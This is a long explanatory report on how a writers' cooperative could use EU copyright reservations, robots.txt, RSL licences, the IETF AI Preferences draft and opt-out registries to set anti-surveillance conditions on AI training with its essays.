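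The requirement of wide adoption makes it hard for a signal that sets ethical conditions, meaning "train only on these terms", to get on the list. The signal would need many users first, but authors have little reason to use one that developers are free to ignore.

Paul Keller, who helps edit a draft vocabulary for such signals, explains in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* that software can act reliably on reservations only if everyone uses the same terms with the same meanings. Rightholders and developers have struggled to agree even on terms for training and search, and "mass surveillance" would be far harder to define.

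Article 53 also only requires developers to respect a refusal, which they can do by leaving the essays out of their training data. It doesn't require them to read or accept the cooperative's licence.

### The Advocate General's advice

The Court of Justice of the European Union decides what the directive means, and its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on articles from the publisher's news sites and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in its answers. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the answers.

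Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion isn't binding, but the judges often follow such opinions, as KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes. They have not ruled yet.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relied on a special right for press publishers that covers only "online use" of their publications, and he didn't regard training as such a use.

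Szpunar nevertheless addressed these hypothetical questions for completeness, cautioning that some of his views on them are provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). In his view, training involves copying works, and Article 4 generally permits it. According to KIberblick, the developer must have lawful access, which rules out obvious pirate sites. Szpunar also rejected a narrower reading based on the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice its owner.

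If the judges agree with him, the cooperative will have no copyright claim over ordinary training in the EU unless it has reserved its rights. If they also share his view that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of what AI will bring about, they are unlikely to see copyright as a tool for enforcing AI ethics.

He was more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. A chatbot that fetches an article can infringe the press publishers' right by bypassing a paywall, or by reusing the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that facts remain free to use. The cooperative might qualify as a press publisher if it runs its site like a regularly updated magazine. That would give it some control over answers based on its essays, but none over surveillance.

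Reserving rights is supposed to put authors in a position to negotiate, but critics doubt that it does. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them unsourced. He says no competition authority has confirmed the central assumption, that publishers can bargain. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe into licensing AI from foreign multinationals without solving the problem of creators' consent.

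### Memorised text in the Munich judgments

A year before Szpunar's opinion, the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its order of 11 November 2025 covers copies of the lyrics in the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models and in ChatGPT's answers. The court accepted that the mining exception can cover copies a developer makes to prepare and analyse training data, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the model and that users can retrieve, because storing a text is not the same as extracting information from it.

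Szpunar's general view of training does not necessarily conflict with this, because he was describing the usual case, in which a text leaves no retrievable copy in the model. On the Munich court's reasoning, a developer needs permission for any essays its model has memorised, even if the cooperative has never reserved its rights. A reservation matters for the much larger number of copies that developers make while building a model.

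### Training outside the Union

A developer can try to avoid an EU reservation by copying the essays outside the EU. Copyright law is territorial, so EU rules govern copying within the EU, and a reservation only removes an exception in those rules.

GEMA tested the limits of reserving rights in its case against Suno, an American company whose AI system generates songs. Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), Suno copied the songs from YouTube by getting around a technical measure against downloading. GEMA had published a mining reservation on its own website.

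The Munich court ordered Suno to stop copying six works, including for training in the United States, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing August 2026* (2026) reports that the court applied both American and German copyright law. The order shows that a European court may be willing to judge training that took place in America. But a reservation under Article 4(3) has no direct role in American law, which has no mining exception for rightsholders to opt out of.

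The cooperative could not count on the same result. Suno's product competes with the music it was trained on, and Suno bypassed a technical barrier to get that music, whereas a general chatbot might be trained on essays that anyone can read. The court also limited the damages, awarding them for copies in the model, for offering the service in Germany and for the songs it produced, but not for the training copies made in America.

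A claim over copies in Germany is a more practical way to reach a foreign developer. Suno's model runs on servers in Germany to give German users fast responses, so the court could treat memorised songs in the model as copies located there. The cooperative could make the same argument about any essay it can show a model has memorised, wherever the training took place.

The United Kingdom's mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies the essays there for commercial training generally needs a licence whether or not the cooperative has reserved its rights. That makes British law a better basis for an ethical condition than EU law, but only for copying in Britain. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, during a trial in London because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.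 Japanese law is more permissive than EU law. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act permits copying for data analysis, including by companies, unless it would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, and authors have no general right to opt out.

The AI Act may apply to copying that European copyright law does not cover. According to recital 106, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect reservations, wherever the copying for training took place. That wording would cover a company that copied the essays in Japan and sells its model in France. But a recital only explains a law and helps judges interpret it. The company could argue that Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't govern copying in Japan.

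The recital is still good evidence that legislators wanted the duty to apply to models brought into the European market, and a large developer would rather keep access to that market than train on a few more essays. But the Commission enforces the duty, so the cooperative would have to persuade it to act.

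## Stating the condition so that a crawler can read it

In Europe, a reservation of rights is safest when ordinary crawling software can recognise it. Machine-readable terms would also help well-meaning developers anywhere, because nobody will read the footers of 12,000 essays by hand. Crawlers that look for instructions usually check robots.txt, so the cooperative should start there.

### A robots.txt file, line by line

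Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, when website owners needed a way to manage the growing number of crawlers. It spread by convention. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as a formal standard, RFC 9309, only in 2022. The cooperative's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/sample

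User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /members/
# Train only if nobody supplies the model for mass surveillance.
```

Each group of rules applies to the crawlers named in the "User-agent" lines above it. The asterisk stands for every crawler without its own group. The next line is a request that those crawlers not fetch any address that begins with /drafts/, and the "Allow" line makes an exception for a sample. If two rules match the same address, the crawler follows the longer one.

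In the second group, the publisher asks the crawlers that collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic to stay off the whole site. The slash in the rule matches every address because every address begins with one. The third group is for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The last line begins with "#", which marks a comment, so crawlers skip it. Some publishers still put legal terms in comments. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) cites the New York Times, whose file has listed prohibited uses there.

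An easy mistake in this file may let Common Crawl fetch the drafts. Under the rules in Koster (2022), *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a crawler that finds a group with its own name obeys that group and ignores the one with the asterisk. To keep Common Crawl out of the drafts, the cooperative would have to repeat the /drafts/ line under CCBot.

RFC 9309 doesn't define categories of crawler, so the cooperative has to name each AI crawler. If it lists the ones it knows, a crawler launched next year will fall under the asterisk, the rule for all unnamed crawlers. If it blocks all unnamed crawlers and lists the search engines it wants to allow, it will also block any new search engine. *The case for the robots exclusion protocol*, written for a 2024 workshop, suggested letting sites address categories such as "SEARCH" or "GENAI".

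These rules also govern only fetching, so once the cooperative admits a crawler, nothing in the file limits what its operator does with the page. Academic researchers and AI companies both use Common Crawl's archive, and the cooperative can only admit CCBot for all of them or for none. Google has defined a name, Google-Extended, that belongs to no separate crawler. A site can disallow it to keep its pages out of training for Google's Gemini models. That works only because Google chose to offer it, and a site can still only allow or refuse training, without setting conditions.

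### Formats that describe later use

Several newer formats let publishers set terms for how content is used after a crawler fetches it. They differ in how much a publisher can express and in whether the terms apply to a whole site, a page or a single file.

| Format | What a publisher can express | Where it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which addresses a named crawler may fetch | Site, by path |
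| Content Signals | Yes or no to search, AI input and AI training | Site, in robots.txt |
| ai.txt | Yes or no to training and to particular actions, such as translating | Site or parts of its content |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | Whether mining is reserved, with a link to a policy | Site, page or file |
| Really Simple Licensing | Uses, types of user, countries, payment, reporting and licences | Site, page, feed or file |

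Content Signals come from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. The "AI input" signal covers giving a page to a model that has already been trained, for example so a chatbot can answer a question from it. The cooperative could allow or refuse this use separately from training, but it couldn't attach a condition to either.

Several proposals share the name ai.txt. Hutiri and colleagues describe one from 2025 that has its own small language for AI actions, including clipping, rephrasing and transcribing. The language describes what a model does with a text, but the cooperative cares about who uses the model and for what.

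The TDM Reservation Protocol, from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), suits the cooperative better. A publisher can put a file called tdmrep.json in a standard directory on its server, as W3C's *Technique based on a well known file hosted on the origin server* explains. The file states which parts of the site are reserved against text and data mining and can link to a policy with the terms for getting permission. A crawler that can't interpret the policy still finds the reservation. The reservation and the policy match the cooperative's strategy in Europe, which is to reserve everything and then license.

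#### How far RSL can go

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is the most expressive of the five. *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (Boyer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a machine-readable licence file, which a site announces with a "License" line in robots.txt. The editors include staff of Condé Nast, Ziff Davis and Yahoo, and much of the specification is about payment.

RSL's vocabulary has no term for surveillance. The closest option is a ban on "government" users, a label Boyer and colleagues apply to whoever is responsible for the automated use, not to whoever benefits from the output. Such a ban would stop a public weather service from training on the essays but would let a private company train a model on them and sell it to an intelligence agency.

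RSL's reporting requirement is a better place for the cooperative's surveillance ban than a new element, because RSL software must ignore elements it doesn't recognise. A publisher can demand regular compliance reports and point to a profile that specifies what they must contain. The cooperative could write a profile that asks for the address of the developer's published values and a yearly statement that the developer doesn't supply models for mass surveillance. Software that doesn't recognise the profile must treat the training as unlicensed.

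An optional extension lets a site require each crawler to obtain a licence from a server before it fetches anything, even if the licence is free. A developer whose crawler obtained a licence this way would find it hard to deny having seen the terms. The main weakness of a notice in a footer is that a developer can more easily deny having seen it.

These rules bind only software whose makers have adopted RSL. The supporters featured on RSL's home page, *The content rights standard for the Internet*, are mostly publishers and web infrastructure companies, and none is a leading AI developer.

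### The AI Preferences draft of August 2026

Developers are more likely to follow the IETF's own format. It would update RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, and developers that signed the European Union's Code of Practice have promised to follow later IETF versions of that standard. The format is still a draft, and its editors warn that the text doesn't reflect consensus.

The August version, Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, defines two categories. AI model training means using a text to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates content. Search means using a text in an application that mainly selects items and directs people to them. Search results must link to the original, and excerpts must help users judge whether a result is relevant. Summaries don't count as search. A site that allows search also allows the training that search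 needs, if the resulting models are used only for search.

A publisher can allow or disallow each category, and a recipient arrives at one of three outcomes: allowed, disallowed or unknown. A typical statement is `train-ai=n, search=y`. Software processes it in these steps:

1. It parses the statement into labels and values. If parsing fails, for instance because a label contains a capital letter, every preference is unknown.
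2. It looks up the label for each category it knows, `train-ai` and `search`, and ignores any other label.
3. It ignores any parameters, which are extra details attached to a value after a semicolon.
4. It records `y` as allowed and `n` as disallowed. Any other value, or none, gives unknown.

Keller and Thomson do not say how a developer should treat an unknown preference. A developer could treat it as permission, unless the law requires otherwise.

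*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a companion draft, covers how to attach a statement to a text. A site can put the statement on a "Content-Usage" line in robots.txt, for all addresses or only those under one path. It can also send the statement in an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends with each page. The cooperative should do both. Unlike robots.txt, a header stays with the essay in Common Crawl's archive, though not in the plain text that dataset builders extract. Neither method works retroactively. A new preference applies only after a crawler has fetched the new robots.txt file and fetched the page again.

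If several statements apply to the same text, the most restrictive one applies. For example, if robots.txt disallows training and the header allows it, training is not allowed. Within a single statement, though, a repeated label takes its last value, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` allows training.

Keller and Thomson expect a developer's contract that explicitly permits training to prevail over a machine-readable refusal, unless the contract's terms provide otherwise. This would let the cooperative refuse everyone publicly and still license individual developers.

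The draft lets a recipient choose "whether to follow those preferences", and Keller and Thomson don't say how it should choose. The working group couldn't have gone much further, because its charter, in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training.

### The disputes behind two categories

In the autumn of 2025 the draft had four categories: automated processing of any kind, AI training, generative AI training and search. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes how that scheme failed in October. A search company confirmed that it needs to train models on the pages in its index to produce good results. A site that refused training might therefore have dropped out of search. The group then treated the training that search needs as part of search. It couldn't agree to call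 this category "search", however, so it used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

In November the group discussed the broadest category, automated processing. Publishers wanted a way to refuse uses nobody had thought of yet. Critics objected that the category would also cover screen readers, automatic captions and other tools for disabled people. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated record of the meetings, describes the group as effectively "back to square one" after an earlier attempt to approve the draft failed. By March 2026 the editors had removed many of the contested terms, and the chairs were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product", according to minutes published by the IETF (2026).

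The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a participant's proposal that a site's terms of use should prevail over its machine-readable preferences. Others replied that terms a site posts unilaterally differ from a negotiated agreement, and that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal documents. The passage on separate agreements therefore clearly covers a signed contract, but a developer could dispute whether it covers a licence that the cooperative has merely posted.

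Participants at the same meeting argued about chatbot answers composed from pages the chatbot has just fetched. Small publishers were losing visitors to these answers, and some participants wanted a way to refuse this use of their pages. One participant objected that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The August draft did not include this use.

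In September, Keller and Thomson put it back. Version 08, still the latest at the end of November, has a third category, AI use, for text that a generative model receives as input without the user supplying it directly. The editors haven't settled whether pasting a link counts as supplying the text. The new version also contains a proposal that anyone who distributes a model should pass on the preferences attached to its training data. This resembles a flow-down clause, but it would pass on only preferences about training, AI use and search, and the group hasn't decided whether to keep the proposal.

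Version 08 also explicitly excludes from its training category models used only for classification, ranking or scoring, even if they write out their reasons. An agency could train a model to score intercepted messages for signs of a crime, and `train-ai=n` would not apply. This is one of the uses the cooperative most wants to prevent, and no other label covers it now that the broad category is gone. The cooperative should therefore keep its wider reservation against all text and data mining, in prose and in a tdmrep.json file.

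### How a condition becomes plain permission

Suppose the cooperative tries to put its surveillance ban into the IETF format:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=y;if="no-surveillance"
```

The line is valid. Software parses it into the label `train-ai`, the value `y` and a parameter called `if`. The draft defines no parameters, and software must ignore unknown ones, so it discards `if="no-surveillance"` and records that the cooperative allows training. The cooperative has given unconditional permission in the place where developers are most likely to look. In Europe, a developer could also cite the line as evidence that the cooperative hadn't reserved its rights.

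Other ways of writing the condition fail differently:

| Statement | Outcome for AI training |
|---|---|
| `train-ai=y;if="no-surveillance"` | Allowed |
| `train-ai="no-surveillance"` | Unknown |
| `train-ai-ethically=y` | Unknown |
| `train-ai=n;unless="no-surveillance"` | Disallowed |

Standards bodies often require software to ignore anything it doesn't recognise, so that old programs keep working when somebody adds a feature. This is harmless for minor details but risky for conditions, because software that ignores a limit on a permission treats the permission as broader than it is. Ignoring an exception to a refusal only makes the refusal broader, which leaves the author no worse protected.

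Even if the IETF defined a parameter for conditions, crawlers built before then would still ignore it and read only `y`. While those crawlers remain in use, a condition is safe only when attached to `n`.

The cooperative should therefore refuse training and point to its licence:

```
License: [full address of the cooperative's RSL file]

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /members/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
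```

RSL defines the "License" line, and crawlers that don't support it can ignore it and still read the rest of the file correctly. The RSL file can offer the essays for training under the cooperative's conditions and link to their full text. The new robots.txt no longer blocks OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, because a developer that accepts the licence must be able to fetch the essays. The new robots.txt also has only one group. If the cooperative later adds a group for a named crawler, it must repeat the "Content-Usage" line there, or that crawler will find no preference.

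The licence needs one more sentence, because a developer that reads both files will find a refusal in one and an offer in the other:

> The machine-readable refusal of AI training on this site does not apply to anyone who meets the conditions of this licence.

The safer form does not convey the offer, at least to most crawlers. A program that reads only the preference finds the same `n` it would find on a site that refuses any involvement with AI, and it leaves the essays out. A developer that would gladly have published its values never learns that doing so would have met the condition. Anyone counting opt-outs would also count the cooperative as refusing training outright, so the count would not show the demand for ethical terms. The cooperative can partly make up for this by writing to developers directly. When one signs, the cooperative can add a group that gives that company's crawler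 `train-ai=y` and leave the refusal out of the headers it sends to that crawler.

### Should the vocabulary be richer?

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI think a yes or no is far too crude because it forces an artist to choose between consenting to every future use of a model and giving up every beneficial one. They propose checking consent each time someone asks a trained model to generate something. One AI agent would identify the artists and works named in the request. Another would look up their conditions in a registry, where anything not listed counts as refused. The model would generate the result only if the request met those conditions.

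In one example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The registry shows that Grimes allows her voice on a user's own material but not on other people's songs, so the system declines and helps the user change the request. An artist could also limit where people share the results, or withdraw consent later.

This would help a singer whose name appears in prompts, but it would do much less for the cooperative. An analyst who asks a model to search intercepted messages for suspects doesn't mention an essay, so the system would have nothing to look up. Hutiri and colleagues accept that consent to training remains a binary choice, that nobody has established how accurately such a system could check requests, and that it needs the industry's cooperation.

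At the November meetings, one participant also made a commercial argument for richer signals. They warned that crude categories favour large companies that bundle services, such as search with AI summaries, because a site then has to accept or refuse the whole bundle.

Those who want a simple vocabulary can cite GEOPRIV, an earlier IETF group on privacy preferences for location data. Another participant recalled that its very specific preferences never came into wide use. The current IETF group has struggled for more than a year to define even "search". In addition, no crawler could check a surveillance ban while fetching a page.

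The case for simplicity is stronger for ethical conditions. Software only has to stop unless somebody has accepted a licence, and people can judge whether the developer meets the terms. RSL already supports this at scale, because many sites can refer to one shared licence by the same address, which software treats as a fixed identifier. A developer's lawyers could read the licence once, decide whether the company can comply, and add the identifier to a list of licences its crawlers accept. The cooperative would have to replace its own wording with a text that many other publishers use, since few companies would pay a lawyer to review a licence that covers a single site.

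## Entering works in an opt-out registry

A line in robots.txt covers only the cooperative's own site. If a reader reposts an essay elsewhere, the other site's file governs that copy, and a new line doesn't remove essays from earlier crawls. An opt-out registry can help with both problems. An entry can identify the essay itself instead of its location, so it also applies to copies on sites the cooperative doesn't control. A developer can check the registry just before training, even years after the crawl.

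To enter an essay in the registry, the cooperative shows that it has the authority to opt the essay out, identifies the essay and publishes its refusal. Developers then have to query the registry.

### Showing who owns the essay

Copyright needs no registration, so most works have no official record of who owns them. If a registry requires no proof of ownership, a stranger could register the cooperative's essays, or a prankster could register all of Wikipedia. Requiring a lot of proof, however, will deter individual writers from registering their work.

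CommonsDB, a pilot funded by the European Union, has tried a middle course. It lists works that are openly licensed or out of copyright, rather than refusals, but it faces the same problem of identity. According to Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, each entry carries a timestamp and a signature made with a cryptographic key tied to a web domain. The cooperative could easily provide such a signature, but it would prove only that whoever controls the domain made the entry on a certain date, not that the members wrote the essays. A site that had copied the essays could produce an equally valid signature.

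CommonsDB also uses certificates that tie a signature to a verified organisation. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project's strategy paper, which calls identity "the hard part" and says such credentials are still rare among institutions with relevant collections. If few museums have them, a cooperative of 200 writers probably won't either.

### Identifying the essay

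The simplest identifier is a web address, but it doesn't identify copies of the text posted elsewhere. An exact fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from every character of the text. It works on any site, but changing one comma produces a different code. Even a faithful copy can fail to match if two extraction programs treat a heading or a line break differently.

A similarity fingerprint changes only slightly when the text does. One common method, MinHash, starts by listing every overlapping run of, say, five words. The similarity of two texts, J, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. To avoid storing all the runs, the program turns them into numbers with 64 different formulas, finds the smallest number each formula produces, and keeps one bit (a 0 or a 1) of each. For any formula, the two texts have the same smallest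 number with probability J. When they don't, the stored bits still agree half the time by luck. The expected share of agreeing bits is therefore:

J + (1 − J)/2 = (1 + J)/2

Suppose an essay has 1,100 words and therefore 1,096 five-word runs. If somebody reposts it with ten scattered words changed, each change replaces five runs, leaving 1,046 shared runs out of 1,146. J is then about 0.91, and about 61 of the 64 bits agree. If somebody else quotes 150 words of it in an 800-word blog post, the two texts share 146 runs out of 1,746, J is about 0.08, and about 35 bits agree. But unrelated texts agree on 32 bits on average, and roughly a quarter of unrelated pairs reach 35 by chance, so a registry that set its threshold low enough to catch the quotation would also block about a quarter of the web.

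A Spanish translation shares almost no runs of text with the original. Detecting it requires a semantic fingerprint, which a language model computes from the text's meaning. But the fingerprint could also match another writer's essay that makes the same argument, and copyright doesn't forbid making the same argument.

| Copy of the essay | Web address | Exact fingerprint | Similarity fingerprint | Semantic fingerprint |
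|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposted word for word | Misses | Catches, if extraction gives identical text | Catches | Catches |
| Reposted with ten words changed | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Translated into Spanish | Misses | Misses | Misses | May catch |
| 150 words quoted in a blog post | Misses | Misses | Misses | Usually misses |

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024, combines several of these fingerprints in one code. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* compares such a code to DNA and argues that nobody can strip it out during copying, because software computes it from the file. That is an advantage over a notice in a footer, but the argument is stronger for photographs and recordings than for prose, which people routinely excerpt, translate and paraphrase.

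The cooperative could catch quotations by registering every paragraph separately, at perhaps ten entries per essay. It may not want to, because quoting is often lawful without permission and most of the blog post is the blogger's own writing. The missed translation matters more, because it gives the model the whole essay and authors normally control translations. The cooperative can register only the translations it finds.

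### Publishing the entry and querying it

Anyone can inspect an open list, including an author who wants to check an entry or a judge who wants to know what a developer could have seen. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the legal opt-out requests it had received because many users of its archive didn't know about them. But an unscrupulous developer can use an open list of addresses to find writing that somebody thought worth protecting. A list of fingerprints reveals much less, since nobody can reconstruct an essay from its fingerprint.

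If the list is private, developers must send their queries to its operator, who then learns what each company is about to train on. Speed is also a problem. The Olmo 3 team had 9.7 billion documents left after removing duplicates, and checking them all at a thousand queries a second would take 112 days.

CommonsDB avoids both difficulties by letting developers keep a synchronised copy of the registry on their own machines. *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a copy with 6.5 million records ran on a Mac mini. Outsiders cannot see a developer's queries to its local copy, so they also cannot tell whether it checked the registry at all.

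### Spawning's Do Not Train registry

Spawning, a start-up founded by artists and engineers, runs the best-known opt-out registry for AI training, called Do Not Train. In 2022 it launched Have I Been Trained, a website where people could search LAION-5B, the image dataset at issue in *Kneschke v. LAION*, and add pictures to the registry. An image search is little use to essayists, but Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* explains that a site owner can register a whole domain on the same website. The cooperative could do this in a minute, but the entry would cover only works at that domain and miss copies reposted elsewhere.

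TCAI, an American group that campaigns for AI transparency, names Stability AI as one of two large developers connected with the registry. In December 2022, Stability AI promised not to train Stable Diffusion 3 on opted-out images. By March 2023, Spawning was reporting more than 80 million of them. The promise covered only Stability AI's own training data and removed nothing from LAION's published list, which other developers could still use. Stability AI has not published the list of images used to train Stable Diffusion 3, so artists can't use it to check whether their work was left out.

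Developers can consult the registry through DataDiligence, a free program that checks several kinds of opt-out before training. Spawning argues in *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* that training is the right time to check, because a dataset may be months or years old by then and the author may have changed their mind or signed a licence. It cites the Hamburg court's separation of building a dataset from training on it, but concedes that the court didn't address checks at training time. The cooperative has a better argument, which is that each copy made during training needs its own legal basis, so in Europe an entry made after the crawl could still apply to those copies. A late entry does not affect a model that has already been trained.

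The project has slowed down. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in a catalogue of data-licensing initiatives, lists the registry as a work in progress and gives its latest update as a face-search feature in September 2025. The companion entry, *Spawning Data Diligence*, dates the program's latest release to October 2024 and warns that the program covers only the opt-out methods it recognizes. Really Simple Licensing and the IETF's preference format both came after that release.

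### OpenAI's Media Manager

On 7 May 2024, OpenAI announced a registry of its own, Media Manager, which it planned to release by 2025. Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* that it would let creators claim their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them. One musician immediately objected that it did not address what OpenAI had already scraped.

OpenAI missed its deadline for releasing the opt-out tool. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported that the last update, in August 2024, had described the tool as still in development, and that OpenAI had since stopped mentioning it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, had predicted that most creators would never hear of such a tool, but that it would still be used to defend training on their work.

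His objection applies to any registry, since authors who don't know about it won't appear in it. A registry run by one developer has the further defect that its entries bind nobody else. The cooperative would have to register 12,000 essays again with every company that built one, and each company could close its registry whenever it liked.

### The European plans

A public registry would avoid that duplication. In February 2025, the European Commission invited bids for a study of one, with an estimated budget of €300,000. In *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), the Commission asked for a registry based on individual works, either central or spread across a network.

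The European Parliament took up the idea before the study was finished. On 10 March 2026 it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). In the resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the Parliament proposed that the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which already registers trade marks, manage a list of the works that authors exclude from training. The Parliament wanted taking part to be simple and cheap, and refusals that authors had already expressed elsewhere to remain valid. The resolution is not binding.

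The Commission's reply, the *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, was non-committal about the EUIPO's role. The Commission wrote that it was finalising its study, that fingerprinting would be a "complementary means" of reserving rights, and that a registry must not circumvent the Berne Convention, which forbids countries to make copyright depend on formalities such as registration. This limit helps the cooperative by making it hard for a developer to argue that any essay missing from the registry is free to use.

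Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, reports that the July 2026 study found a registry feasible and recommended starting with a pilot. The EUIPO would host a central search layer, and national bodies or the societies that collect royalties for authors would take the registrations. Besides fingerprints, the registry could hold a list of websites to exclude before crawling. McCarthy reports that the Commission had announced plans for the pilot by September. The registry is not yet open, so nobody can register an essay there.

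Keller and Posth (2026), who helped build CommonsDB, point out in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* that the study doesn't settle who should govern the system. They want many registries run by the communities that know the works, with the EUIPO certifying them and combining their records. Under that plan, a federation of writers' groups could run a registry and verify its own members, which would ease the identity problem.

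STM, which represents scientific publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain without settling whether AI companies will comply. From the technology industry, Project DISCO's *Copyright & AI* argues that opt-outs attached to individual files don't scale, because people alter or strip the data and it can't reliably show who owns the work. Fingerprints largely solve the problem of stripping, but they don't establish ownership. STM's objection is more serious for the cooperative, because a registry makes a refusal easier to find but doesn't change a developer's reasons for ignoring it.

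### Why registries record refusals, and what a condition would need

All these registries record roughly the same information, which is whether a developer may train on a work. Software can act on a yes or no across billions of documents, and European law gives authors only a right to refuse. An ethical condition also depends on facts about the developer, which a fingerprint of an essay doesn't contain.

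Some registries go slightly further. CommonsDB stores the address of a standard licence with each work. SoundExchange, an American music royalty collector, plans a registry with the values "Reserved", "Contact RO" (rights owner) and "Not Indicated", according to the industry newsletter PTN (2025). The cooperative could use "Contact RO" to invite negotiation, but a developer would learn nothing about the terms until it made contact.

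A field for conditions would need a little more. An entry might look like this:

```
Work:       [ISCC of the essay]
Declared by: [the cooperative's domain, with signature and date]
Training:   refused
Except:     developers listed under [licence address], version 2
Accepted:   [names of developers, each with a date]
```

A program that reads only the third line will treat the work as refused, which is the safe mistake. The fourth line points to a fixed version of the licence, so neither side can later dispute which terms applied. The last line is the most important because it turns an ethical judgement into something software can check. A developer's program only has to check whether the company is on the list, without having to determine what counts as mass surveillance. If each developer signs its own line on the list, the list is also evidence of a contract.

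The cooperative could remove a company from its list for taking a surveillance contract, and the company's next check would return a refusal. This fits the redrafted clause 3, which depends on a developer's conduct at the moment of copying. Training can take weeks, so the licence would have to specify which check counts, such as the last one before each training run begins.

Somebody still has to decide which companies belong on the list. The planned European registry is unlikely to rule on surveillance contracts, since it would neither judge ownership nor include a licensing marketplace, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. The cooperative could decide for its own essays, but, as with licences, developers are more likely to heed a list that many publishers share. Those publishers would have to pay somebody to investigate the companies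 on it, and they would need an appeal procedure, because a company removed by mistake would lose access to all their texts at once.

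## Checking whether developers comply

A robots.txt line or a registry entry keeps the cooperative's essays out of a model only if the developer acts on it. Researchers can check part of this from outside by recording what site owners ask for and watching which crawlers visit pages that are off limits to them. They can't see what a company does with a page after fetching it. Almost all the evidence is about refusals, and a developer that obeys a refusal by leaving the essays out, or pays a publisher for access, hasn't accepted an ethical condition by doing so.

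### What websites ask for

Refusals spread quickly after companies began naming their AI crawlers in 2023. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, to recover old robots.txt files and terms of service for the sites in three AI training corpora. They counted a token as restricted if its site fully blocked at least one crawler run by an AI developer or a web archive. Restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the tokens in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent protocol. They covered more than a quarter of tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

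Refusals are much rarer as a share of all websites. For the five-country crawl, Lawenda took every domain in those countries that Common Crawl had recorded from July to September 2026 and downloaded each site's robots.txt file, home page and other files that could contain an opt-out. A site counted as opting out if it completely blocked a named AI crawler, used a signal such as Cloudflare's, or contained a written refusal. A block on all crawlers didn't count, because it doesn't mention AI. The opt-out rate ranged from 0.70% of reachable sites in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

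The two sets of figures are compatible because large sites opt out far more often than small ones. Of the 131 German sites among the 10,000 most popular in the world, 31.3% opted out. A developer that honored every opt-out would therefore lose a larger share of text than of sites.

Platform and hosting defaults set between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. On platforms that refuse AI training by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners must switch it on. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

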